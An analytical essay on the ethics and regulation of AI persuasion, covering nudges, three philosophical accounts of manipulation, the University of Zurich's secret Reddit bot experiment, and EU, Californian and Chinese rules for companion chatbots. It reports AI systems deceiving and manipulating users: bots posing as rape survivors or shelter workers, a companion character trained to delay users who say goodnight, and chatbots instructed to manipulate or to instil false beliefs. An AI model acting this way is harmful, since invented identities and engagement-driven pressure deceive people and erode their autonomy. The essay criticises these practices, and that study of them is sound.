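Ana and Beth use the same video app. Every evening at nine, when each is most likely to tap, the app puts a ten-minute Spanish lesson at the top of the screen. Ana asked for this in January because she wants to talk to her husband's parents. Beth never asked to learn Spanish, and the company shows her the lesson because lessons sell subscriptions.

The fact that something has to be at the top of both screens doesn't justify either nudge. But Ana's goal gives the system a standard for what counts as a mistake. If she spends the evening on cat videos, she may well agree that she slipped, whereas there is no reason to think Beth has made a mistake by watching the same videos.

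Telling Ana that the lesson is there because she asked for it would probably not put her off, but telling Beth that the company hopes to sell her a subscription might, so it is more important to tell Beth. The company should also judge Ana's nudge by whether her Spanish improves, but it can judge Beth's by taps and sales alone.

Ana's nudge is acceptable as long as she can easily stop it if she changes her mind. Beth's is advertising, not libertarian paternalism, because the company isn't trying to make her better off. It may be harmless, and she may even discover that she loves Spanish, but the company should label it and let her turn it off.

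Ana still faces risks even though she chose the goal. She could come to depend on the nine o'clock prompt, and the company controls her screen as much as it controls Beth's. It also knows more about Ana, because she told it about her in-laws.

A flu vaccine reminder from Beth's doctor would fall between these cases, because it serves her interests although she didn't ask for it. The doctor can't appeal to a goal Beth has chosen, so he needs good evidence that the vaccine would help her, and he should stop the reminders if she asks.

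## Ethical arguments about persuasion by AI systems

An argument gives a person reasons she can examine and reject, so persuasion seems more respectful than a nudge, which can change what she does without giving her any. But an AI system can still persuade disrespectfully by choosing true reasons purely for their effect, presenting them when someone is too tired to think, or attributing them to a person who doesn't exist.

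Philosophers disagree about which of these practices are manipulative. Emotional pressure for a good cause is hard to justify when honest facts would work. University of Zurich researchers' secret experiment on Reddit was wrong mainly because the bots posed as people with invented lives, which goes well beyond not disclosing that they were bots.

### Whether true reasons are enough

Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, says that a persuader typically wants the other person to do something and to see that doing it is reasonable. Someone can give true reasons while caring only about getting the other person to act.

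Suppose a man wants his wife to stop riding her motorcycle. He never mentions it, but for a month he arranges for accurate articles about crashes to appear in her news feed. She reads them, thinks it over and sells the bike. She may have made the right decision, but she would still have grounds to feel cheated if she found out, because she thought she was reading ordinary news. If he had given her the same articles himself, she could have asked what he had left out.

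Ethical persuasion requires more than true reasons. The person also needs a rough idea of who is giving the reasons and why, and a chance to think and answer back. A chatbot can meet these conditions, since it can name the company behind it and discuss objections for as long as the user likes.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They think its deeper harm is to her autonomy rather than her finances.

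Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for doing it. He needn't act in secret, exploit a weakness or wish her harm. One of Klenk's examples is a school board that displays healthy food more cleverly so that pupils eat better. The pupils probably have good reasons to eat it, but the display isn't meant to reveal those reasons.

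Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree and doesn't have to be hidden.

To compare the three definitions, suppose a gym has a chatbot that openly works for it and tries to get members to renew. Dana's membership is about to run out. The table shows the verdict each definition seems to imply for four things the chatbot might do.

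| What the chatbot does | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends true facts about exercise, only because facts sell renewals | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Openly tries to make Dana feel guilty | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Secretly waits until she is tired, then makes a sound argument | Manipulative | Manipulative | Partly manipulative |
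| Sends forty true facts in ten minutes, sincerely hoping to help her understand | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Probably manipulative |

The guilt trip is the hardest case for a definition based on secrecy. Defenders of the definition can say that Dana knows what the chatbot is doing and can take it into account. If she gives in anyway, she has made her own decision, though for a bad reason. That seems too generous to the gym, because people often know that a relative is guilt-tripping them and still give in.

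Sunstein objects to secrecy as a test on different grounds, arguing that it's unclear how much has to be hidden. A government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology behind them, yet few people would call the pictures covert. One answer is that smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there, whereas Dana can't guess that the chatbot chose eleven at night because she tends to agree to things when she is tired.

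Klenk's verdict on the true facts may seem odd, because Dana could have the same conversation, word for word, with a chatbot designed to inform her. He discusses a similar case in which a nutrition app emails new customers to say that logging an activity in their first week makes most people likely to keep using the app. The email gives customers a reason to log an activity, but if the app sends it only because it works, the aim is to get them to act and the reason is incidental.

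The difference matters when exaggeration works better than the truth, because training a chatbot only to increase renewals does not favour accuracy in that case. In the political experiments, the most persuasive settings were also less accurate. On Klenk's account, a developer has to change what such a system is trained to do, because editing its messages won't fix it.

The drawback of this account is that it counts a great deal as manipulation, including much advertising and a parent's promise of chocolate to a child for going to bed. Klenk accepts this. He doesn't imply that manipulation is always wrong, only that persuasion would have been preferable if everything else were equal. So if Dana called the gym's chatbot manipulative in his sense, she would still need to say how it harmed her to complete her complaint.

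Sunstein's account best fits the message that overwhelms Dana with facts, because she has no time to think even if the sender means well. But his word "sufficiently" is vague. Forty facts might be too many for Dana and still delight a sports scientist, so nobody can judge the message without knowing something about the reader.

### Old advantages in a new persuader

Critics say AI persuasion is a special case because the systems know more than their users, never tire, and can each talk to millions of people, and because some seem like friends. Human persuaders have long had versions of all these advantages.

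Klenk notes that software can learn a lot about people's beliefs and desires from what they do online, even without their names. But doctors also know things about their patients that the patients don't know themselves, and car salesmen have heard the usual objections before. We accept the doctor's advantage because she has a duty to use it for the patient, and the salesman's because buyers expect a sales pitch. A chatbot that sounds like a doctor but is designed to serve a seller is a problem because users may trust it as they would a doctor, even though nobody has a duty to act in their interest.

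A more substantial difference between chatbots and human persuaders is that chatbots don't tire. A salesman eventually has to stop, but a chatbot can answer the fortieth objection as patiently as the first. This helps someone who wants to understand vaccines but bothers someone who has already said no.

Chatbots and television advertising can both reach millions of people. A journalist or competitor can spot a false claim in an advertisement and complain, but chatbot conversations, like personalised feeds, are harder to check, so a system could tell ten thousand people the same falsehood without any of them knowing about the others. However, a company can search its records and correct a chatbot everywhere at once, which it can't do with ten thousand salespeople. Scale is therefore a good reason to let outsiders inspect what a system tells people, but a weaker reason to stop it from persuading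 anyone.

Many salespeople make friendly gestures, such as remembering the names of their customers' children. A con artist may go further and spend months befriending a widow before he mentions an investment. This is wrong because she confided in him for company and he used those confidences to sell her something. Selling through a companion app in the same way wrongs the user for the same reason, even though no person is pretending to like her.

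A company can cheaply run millions of false friendships, while a con artist can keep up only a few and risks exposure whenever his victims meet. This is a good argument for keeping sales pitches and political campaigning out of companion apps altogether, even where the same pitch would be acceptable from a shop's chatbot.

### Pressure in a good cause

Suppose a dog bites a man in a country with rabies. The disease is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but prompt vaccination prevents it. The man refuses the vaccine because he has read that it is a scam, and a health chatbot has explained the evidence without changing his mind. The chatbot could now tell him to imagine his daughter growing up without him.

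The welfare argument for putting emotional pressure on him is that he could lose his life, and with it every choice he would have made later. A few minutes of pressure seem a small wrong by comparison, and he might well be grateful.

When a chatbot urges a man to get vaccinated by reminding him that his death would hurt his daughter, it isn't clear that this is pressure in an objectionable sense. The harm to his daughter is a reason to get vaccinated, and an appeal to emotion can help someone grasp a fact he already knows. Such an appeal is harder to defend when the emotion is out of proportion to the facts or unrelated to them, as when the chatbot says that it will be heartbroken if he refuses.

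Some philosophers, including Robert Noggle, hold that manipulation means moving someone away from how they ideally ought to think, feel or act. On that view, making someone feel a fear they ought to have is not manipulation. Klenk rejects the view because nudges often bring people closer to the ideal and still seem manipulative.

The autonomy argument starts from the effect of pressure on a person's ability to decide. Klenk argues that manipulated people get less opportunity to assess their own reasons, and he shares Bovens's worry about loss of practice. These effects matter on most views of wellbeing, so someone who argues from welfare can't simply ignore them.

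Giving reasons also lets people catch the persuader's mistakes. If a chatbot explains why a vaccine is safe, a patient can reply that she is allergic to one of the ingredients, but if it makes her feel guilty instead, she has no claim to check. A health service that is sure it is right will sometimes be wrong, and people who are wrong most of the time can use the same technology, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

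The two arguments conflict only if pressure achieves something honest reasons can't. Pressure often doesn't seem necessary to correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues' dialogues about conspiracy theories relied on facts. In a later study, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, GPT-4o used facts to argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief they held. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, their confidence in the belief fell whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI. So a chatbot apparently doesn't need to hide what it is to correct false beliefs.

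Health may be different. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a chatbot told to manipulate people changed more minds about food supplements than one without that instruction. A health service could therefore have to choose between respecting its patients and vaccinating more of them.

Pressure is easiest to defend when the danger is serious and imminent, the evidence is strong, honest reasons have failed, and the operator is willing to tell the person afterwards what it did. The rabies case could meet all of these conditions. An annual flu shot usually doesn't, because most patients face a much smaller risk and have weeks to decide. A health service that put emotional pressure on a million people every autumn might also lead them to distrust it, making them harder to persuade in an emergency.

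### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On 26 April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been testing AI persuasion there. Users post an opinion, ask others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

#### What the bots did

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short account of the study, describes how the bots worked between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post, another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. For about a third of the posts, chosen at random, a model first guessed the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

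The bots also made false claims about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and compared that experience with violent rape. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. They found a first-person claim to an identity, such as a job, a nationality or a traumatic experience, in 42.9% of the comments. A program has none of these, so all such claims were false. They also found that 46.1% "targeted" an identity, but this category could include a general remark about teenagers or American tourists, so the figure doesn't mean that the bots had profiled the person they were answering.

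A language model did the labelling. The researchers checked only 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. Even if the true share of false identities were half the reported share, more than 300 comments would still involve one.

The three accounts of manipulation give different reasons for objecting. For Susser and colleagues, it matters that the influence was covert. Klenk could object that a reply was posted because it won a tournament, and that whether it showed the reader good reasons was incidental. Sunstein's test gives a less clear result, since users had asked for counterarguments and many comments gave them something to think about. But a reader who trusts a survivor's testimony can't reflect on it properly if the survivor doesn't exist.

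#### What the ethics committee advised

The researchers say that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee, which reviewed the project in April 2024, called this study exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

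The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments and Reddit's rules prohibited deceptive impersonation, so the researchers ignored at least the last piece of advice. They could do so because the committee's recommendations were not legally binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

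A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful. This review would catch an insult or dangerous advice, but it evidently didn't exclude a made-up account of rape.

#### Whether the researchers needed consent

In a statement included in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also pointed out that people came to the forum to hear arguments against their own views.

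This argument has some merit. Participants in ordinary persuasion experiments know they are being studied and are paid for their attention. If hostile groups are already using secret bots, society has an interest in knowing how well those bots work.

American rules offer a useful test, although they didn't bind a Swiss team. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions under which an ethics board can waive consent:

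- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The research couldn't practicably happen without it.
- Participants get further information afterwards, where appropriate.

The university said the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that deceiving people in online communities without their consent is not low-risk. Neither side had measured the harm. But a survivor who confided in one of these accounts and later learned it was a program would have a serious complaint even if she suffered no lasting distress.

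The Zurich researchers also probably had a practicable alternative. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports experiments with a riskier aim, in which a chatbot tried to instil false beliefs. Participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and were told in advance that some information might be inaccurate. Those it had tried to mislead then went through a corrective debriefing. However, these designs can't answer the Zurich team's question of how people on their favourite forum respond to a bot they take for a person.

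That question could justify concealing the use of AI, but not inventing identities. A bot can argue that teachers should earn more without claiming to be a teacher, and the team could have told its models never to describe a personal history. The study would then have measured the persuasiveness of AI arguments more cleanly, because nobody could have attributed the results to false testimony.

The team could have sought other kinds of consent besides individual consent. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The team could also have asked members whether they would accept some undisclosed bots over the coming year. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested this, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without being told each one. Bovens makes a similar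 distinction about nudges. The possibility that members would refuse doesn't excuse the team for not asking.

Jaidka and Ahmed add that rules built around individual consent can overlook harm to a community. A forum for changing minds depends on members believing that the people they argue with are sincere. If members start to suspect that every moving story comes from a bot, they are harmed even if no bot ever replied to them. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines require researchers to consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and forbid impersonation on such forums.

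#### Whether to publish

The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do this and that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments in future.

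Opponents of publishing the findings argue that it rewards the researchers for breaking the rules, encourages others to do the same, and uses people's words for a purpose they never agreed to. Supporters argue that keeping the findings secret wouldn't undo the deception, and that publishing them would at least teach the public something about a real danger.

The decision didn't keep the main result secret, because the team's short account still circulates. In it, the team claims that the bots earned deltas three to six times as often as people did. But the researchers counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots had answered, because they left out posts that were later deleted. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticises them for not controlling for other bots and trolls. Reviewers could have examined such problems in a full paper.

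A reasonable compromise would be to deny the researchers a journal article but let independent people check the data and report what they find. The moderators partly achieved this by releasing the comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study what the bots wrote without deceiving anyone again, although they could not tell which model wrote which comment.

### A peer who pretends to be convinced

Yuu, the AI peer in Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, sometimes appeared to be persuaded by advice about healthy eating. Argyle (2025) points out that language models can work like very well-trained "confederates", the actors who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments such as Asch's. A company could put a character like Yuu in a diet app, giving every user a confederate.

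Someone else's change of mind is normally evidence, because it might not have happened. If a sceptical friend tries a diet and comes to like it, the diet probably has some merit. But a user learns nothing about food from Yuu's change of mind if a designer decided on it in advance, and a user who takes it seriously has been given false evidence, even if the advice is good.

This distinguishes Yuu from the cartoon neighbour in the walking app. Users know the neighbour is a character, so they can enjoy and copy her without mistaking her walks for a discovery about exercise. A company that wants a persuadable peer could likewise present Yuu openly as a character in a scripted conversation. It could also show comments from real users, including some who gave up.

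If labelling makes the example less effective, the effect depended on the user's mistake, which is a reason for the company to give it up. A psychologist who uses a confederate at least has participants who agreed to take part in a study, and can explain the trick afterwards, but a diet app's users normally get neither protection.

Several staged peers would be worse than one, because they could make an unusual opinion look like the majority view. The Zurich bots seldom appeared together, since their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions. But anyone who can run 33 convincing accounts could put them all in the same discussion.

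### An offer that exploits need

Suppose a company pays people $100 a month for recordings of their conversations at home, which it uses to train speech software. Its pricing system detects that Farah has been searching for payday loans, predicts that she will accept $40, and offers her that. She thinks it over and agrees.

The accounts of manipulation do not explain most of what is wrong here. Farah understands the offer and reflects on it, so it largely passes Sunstein's test. Susser and colleagues could object to the hidden use of her searches, but the company could meet that objection by telling her how it set the price, and she would still be getting $60 less because she was desperate.

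Klenk's account is harder to apply. He considers the promise of chocolate at bedtime manipulative because it isn't meant to show the child why sleep is good for him. But he also suggests that trading is less manipulative than nudging, since a trader has to consider the other side's reasons. Farah's reason is the money. She complains that the price is unfair, which she can do without claiming that anyone manipulated her.

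Like the courier who took a low fee because her rent was due, Farah is better off with the offer than without it, but the company could have paid her the usual $100. Whether a ban on pricing by need would help her depends on how much her recordings are worth to the company. If they are worth $150, it would probably pay her the standard rate, but if they are worth only $50, it would drop her and she would lose the $40.

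Medical researchers have faced a similar problem in challenge studies, which deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. Sen and colleagues summarise the rules these researchers have developed. Payment should be in proportion to a volunteer's time, effort and inconvenience, and not so high that it sways the decision to take part. Researchers also shouldn't choose people because they are vulnerable or unable to refuse.

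These rules guard against both overpaying and underpaying. Someone facing eviction might accept $5,000 to let a company record her children, which she would otherwise never allow. Basing the payment on what she gives up, rather than on how badly she needs the money, addresses both problems.

Even a standard $100 payment will tempt Farah more than it tempts a well-paid neighbour. The company can't remove that difference, but it can make the decision easier to reverse. Volunteers in challenge studies can leave at any time without penalty. Farah should likewise be able to stop the recordings, delete the ones she regrets and keep what she has earned.

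## What laws and developers' rules forbid

A European regulator who wants to ban a chatbot for manipulating people must also show that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whereas a philosopher can call it manipulative without showing any harm. Many companion apps that pester users who try to leave would probably escape the ban. China's new rules forbid such pestering, while California's law mostly requires warnings and a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. AI companies also write rules for their own models, but outsiders have few ways to enforce them.

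The rules are easier to compare when applied to one invented user, Grace, who is 34 and recently divorced. She pays €20 a month for a companion app and spends an hour and a half every night talking to a character called Leo. The company trains its software to keep conversations going, and when Grace says goodnight, Leo usually answers that it has one more thing to tell her. She is short of sleep and has stopped going to choir practice.

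### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans an AI practice when four conditions hold at once:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
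- This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each condition.

#### The technique

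A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for the viewer to notice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines a person's freedom to choose. The ban covers them even when people notice the influence but can't resist it.

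The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulation applies even if nobody meant to manipulate users, although the word "purposefully" seems to require proof of intent. The Commission cites a paper by Carroll and colleagues and explains that a system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation earns good ratings from users.

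Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. Grace's company could say that nobody told Leo to delay her. But it rewarded the software for long conversations, and a reply that prolongs them is a predictable result. A regulator could reasonably argue that Leo's reply is a manipulative technique.

#### The distorted decision

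The second test is whether Leo seriously impairs Grace's ability to decide when to stop. The Commission expects a substantial effect, and regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond. If the system tailors its influence to each user, they can consider how a particular person would respond instead. Regulators don't have to wait for the effect to occur if they have good reason to think the system can produce it.

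In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a reply like Leo's delayed people by little more than a minute, which is minor on one evening. The regulator would have to argue that the delays add up over hundreds of evenings, or that Leo has learned to keep Grace for much longer than it would keep a stranger.

The company would reply that Grace can see the time and knows she is talking to software. But the Commission says an informed decision may require understanding how the system could affect one's behaviour, and Grace may not know that the company trained Leo to keep her talking.

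#### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission looks at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms accumulate. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant. Psychological harm can build up slowly, and the Commission accepts that it is harder to measure.

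The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The first, which illustrates the psychological harm that the ban covers, makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide or violence. The second, which is outside the ban, uses human-like features to be more engaging, without other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Grace's app falls somewhere between them, because she has lost sleep and company but isn't in obvious danger.

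Even if a regulator considered this harm significant, it would still have to connect the harm to Leo's replies. Grace's divorce could explain why she sleeps badly, avoids choir and talks to a chatbot. The Commission says that harm from outside causes doesn't count if the provider could neither foresee nor control them. Correlations from research on heavy chatbot use can't show whether Leo's replies caused the harm.

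The company is best placed to settle the question. It could remove the "one more thing" reply for a random half of its users, then compare how long the two groups stay and how they fare after several months. But it has little reason to run the test if it expects an unfavourable answer.

### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But the regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission reasons that vulnerable people already have less capacity to make one.

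A person in extreme poverty qualifies, and someone who is temporarily unemployed or deep in debt may qualify too. A lonely person doesn't qualify on that ground, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission says the manipulation ban may still apply when a system exploits loneliness, but Grace would probably fail the test for that ban.

If Grace were 15, the regulator would have a stronger case against Leo, though it would still need to establish that significant harm was likely. The Commission describes human-like systems that encourage unhealthy attachment in children, manipulate how long children spend with them and distort their understanding of relationships. It also calls for precaution when the evidence is uncertain and children could be seriously harmed.

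The ban also gives limited protection against offers that exploit need. Farah, who accepted $40 for recordings worth $100 to other people, might qualify for protection because of her debts. But she gained $40, so a regulator would have to find significant harm in the recordings themselves or in what happened to them later.

### What Europe allows as persuasion

The Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people relevant, accurate information and leaves them able to judge it. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when it is personalised to someone's preferences.

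Consent can make an otherwise suspect method acceptable. In one of the Commission's examples, a language app that uses subliminal techniques to speed up learning isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. By contrast, a shop manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

The harm threshold makes some of these distinctions less important in practice. For example, a therapeutic chatbot might use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Susser and colleagues could object that the chatbot manipulates people by influencing them covertly, but the European ban doesn't cover influence that wrongs people only by bypassing their judgement.

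The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act and "interfere the most with the freedoms of others". A broad ban could also cover advertisements, health campaigns and games that do little damage. But under a narrow reading, a small harm to each of a million people may not easily meet the test, although the Commission does count the number of people affected.

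Consumer law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm. A practice need only be likely to lead an average consumer to a commercial decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it badly. If Leo begged Grace not to cancel her subscription, the directive would probably be a better basis for a complaint than the AI Act.

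### Two laws for companion apps

California and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots, so their regulators don't have to rely on a general ban. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. China's interim measures, in effect since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Both exclude ordinary customer service bots.

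The table compares the main provisions. The Chinese column follows City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete translation by a Japanese law firm.

| Subject | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | No rule | Providers may not cater to users excessively so that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not make dependence a goal of the service. |
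| Reminders | Known minors get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Other users get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. | All users learn that they are dealing with AI, and get a reminder about their time after every two hours of continuous use. Users who seem dependent get extra warnings. |
| Minors | Operators must try to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct, if they know the user is a minor. | Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Under-14s need a guardian's consent for other companion services. |
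| Leaving | No rule | The service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and may not obstruct her by continuing the conversation. |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators need a published protocol that includes referral to crisis services. | Providers must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. |

California's law would do almost nothing for Grace. She knows Leo is software, she is an adult, and nothing in the law stops Leo from delaying her. Even if she were 15 and the company knew it, her 90 minutes a night would be too short to trigger the break reminder.

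The Chinese rules fit her case much better. If "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, Leo's reply breaks Article 19 whether or not it harmed her. The provider might argue that "goodnight" is only a pleasantry, but Article 19 lets users ask to leave by typing a keyword, and a companion chatbot should be able to recognise a farewell.

The Chinese ban on inducing dependence is harder to apply, because a regulator apparently also has to show damage to the user's real relationships. In Grace's case, as under European law, the question is whether the AI system caused her to miss choir practice. A specific rule about exits avoids that question, but a company can comply with it and still encourage dependence in another way.

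China's required reminder after two hours of continuous use wouldn't help Grace either, since she stops sooner. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the reminder to signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation of the rules, the reminder is a separate duty that applies to all continuous use, so a provider can't avoid it by deciding that its users show no signs of dependence.

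#### What California took out

An earlier version of California's bill required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the aim as preventing strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally. The law that passed contains neither requirement.

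The ban on encouraging use would have been hard to apply, because a kind or interesting reply also makes people want to return. The ban on unpredictable rewards was more precise, so a regulator could have checked when an app handed out gifts or unlocked messages, without having to decide whether a user had become addicted.

Later amendments weakened the bill in other ways. An analysis for the California Legislature reports that they removed the three-hour reminder for users not known to be minors, replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and exempted some smart speakers and video games. The bill lost some supporters as a result.

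辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares American laws with the draft of the Chinese measures and sees two philosophies. 辛 argues that American law leaves adults to decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while Chinese regulation treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place in a network of human relationships. This description of American law fits the final California law well, but the earlier version would also have restricted what companies could design for adults. The difference between the two systems is therefore partly due to what California's legislators removed from the bill.

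#### Protecting children without knowing their age

California's special duties to children apply only when an operator "knows" the user is a minor, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. An operator that never asks users their age may therefore have fewer duties than one that does. The law requires every operator to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but users can ignore a warning more easily than a change to the product.

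Chinese providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode. This mode must offer limits on use and let guardians receive safety alerts, block characters and restrict spending. Identifying minors protects more children, but a company can't do it reliably without also collecting information about adults. The measures require providers to protect users' privacy when they identify minors, but providers must work out for themselves how much checking is excessive.

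Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would struggle to build features that meet the draft's requirements. For example, a chatbot has to distinguish dependence from enthusiasm before it can warn the right users. The draft banned services that simulate family members for elderly people. The final measures replaced this ban with requirements for guidance and prominent safety warnings.

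In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final measures for relying on a single standard to identify vulnerable groups. They propose also considering a person's mental state. This could help a depressed adult who is not covered by the special protections for children and the elderly, but a company would need very private information to assess someone's mental state. They also want clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect service providers.

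China's measures encourage the use of companion apps for childcare and for keeping elderly people company, and an official quoted in Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names the industry's healthy development as one of their aims. That may explain why the measures contain many duties for providers but no general ban on emotional relationships between adults and chatbots.

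### Example and incentive

These rules cover some kinds of example and incentive as well as what a chatbot tells people. The Chinese measures forbid content for minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour. A character who boasts about skipping meals could break this rule even if it never advises anyone to skip them. Neither the European bans nor California's law has a separate rule on influence by example, although a European regulator could act if a character's conduct exploited children's immaturity and was likely to cause serious harm.

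The Commission discusses incentives in two examples involving children. In one, a toy offers digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. In the other, a game analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Both systems exploit a child's desire for rewards, so the regulator doesn't need to find a false statement or a bad argument.

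For adults, incentives get less attention. In Europe, a system could count as manipulative if it steers people by timing its rewards, as the software in the two-squares experiments did. But participants in those experiments lost a few cents at most, far below any plausible threshold of significant harm. California's abandoned clause would have addressed the timing itself, at least in companion apps.

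### Who checks the companies

European regulators can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Californians who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That law doesn't address dependence, so a user can't sue under it merely because an app made her dependent.

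Chinese authorities can order a provider to stop a service after a serious violation. The general fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, losing the service would matter far more than the fine. According to Latham & Watkins, the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

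The public will find it difficult to tell whether companies comply. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. They won't have to report how long users stay or what happens when users say goodbye. Many referrals could mean that an app detects distress well, or that many of its users are distressed.

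Chinese providers must assess the safety of their own services before launch, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessments must cover how long people use the service and how the provider handles emergencies. Providers submit them to the authorities, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

Outsiders could check some rules without the companies' help. For example, researchers could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit on Chinese apps, counting how many still try to keep a user who asks to leave. But they would need access to a company's plans or reward signal to test a rule against making dependence a goal, because the same friendly reply could come from a system trained to support users' wellbeing or one trained to increase the time they spend on it.

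### Rules that companies write for themselves

Companies can forbid conduct that no law prohibits. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Outsiders can compare a model's replies with these documents. But each company interprets its own rules, decides how to test for violations and can change the rules.

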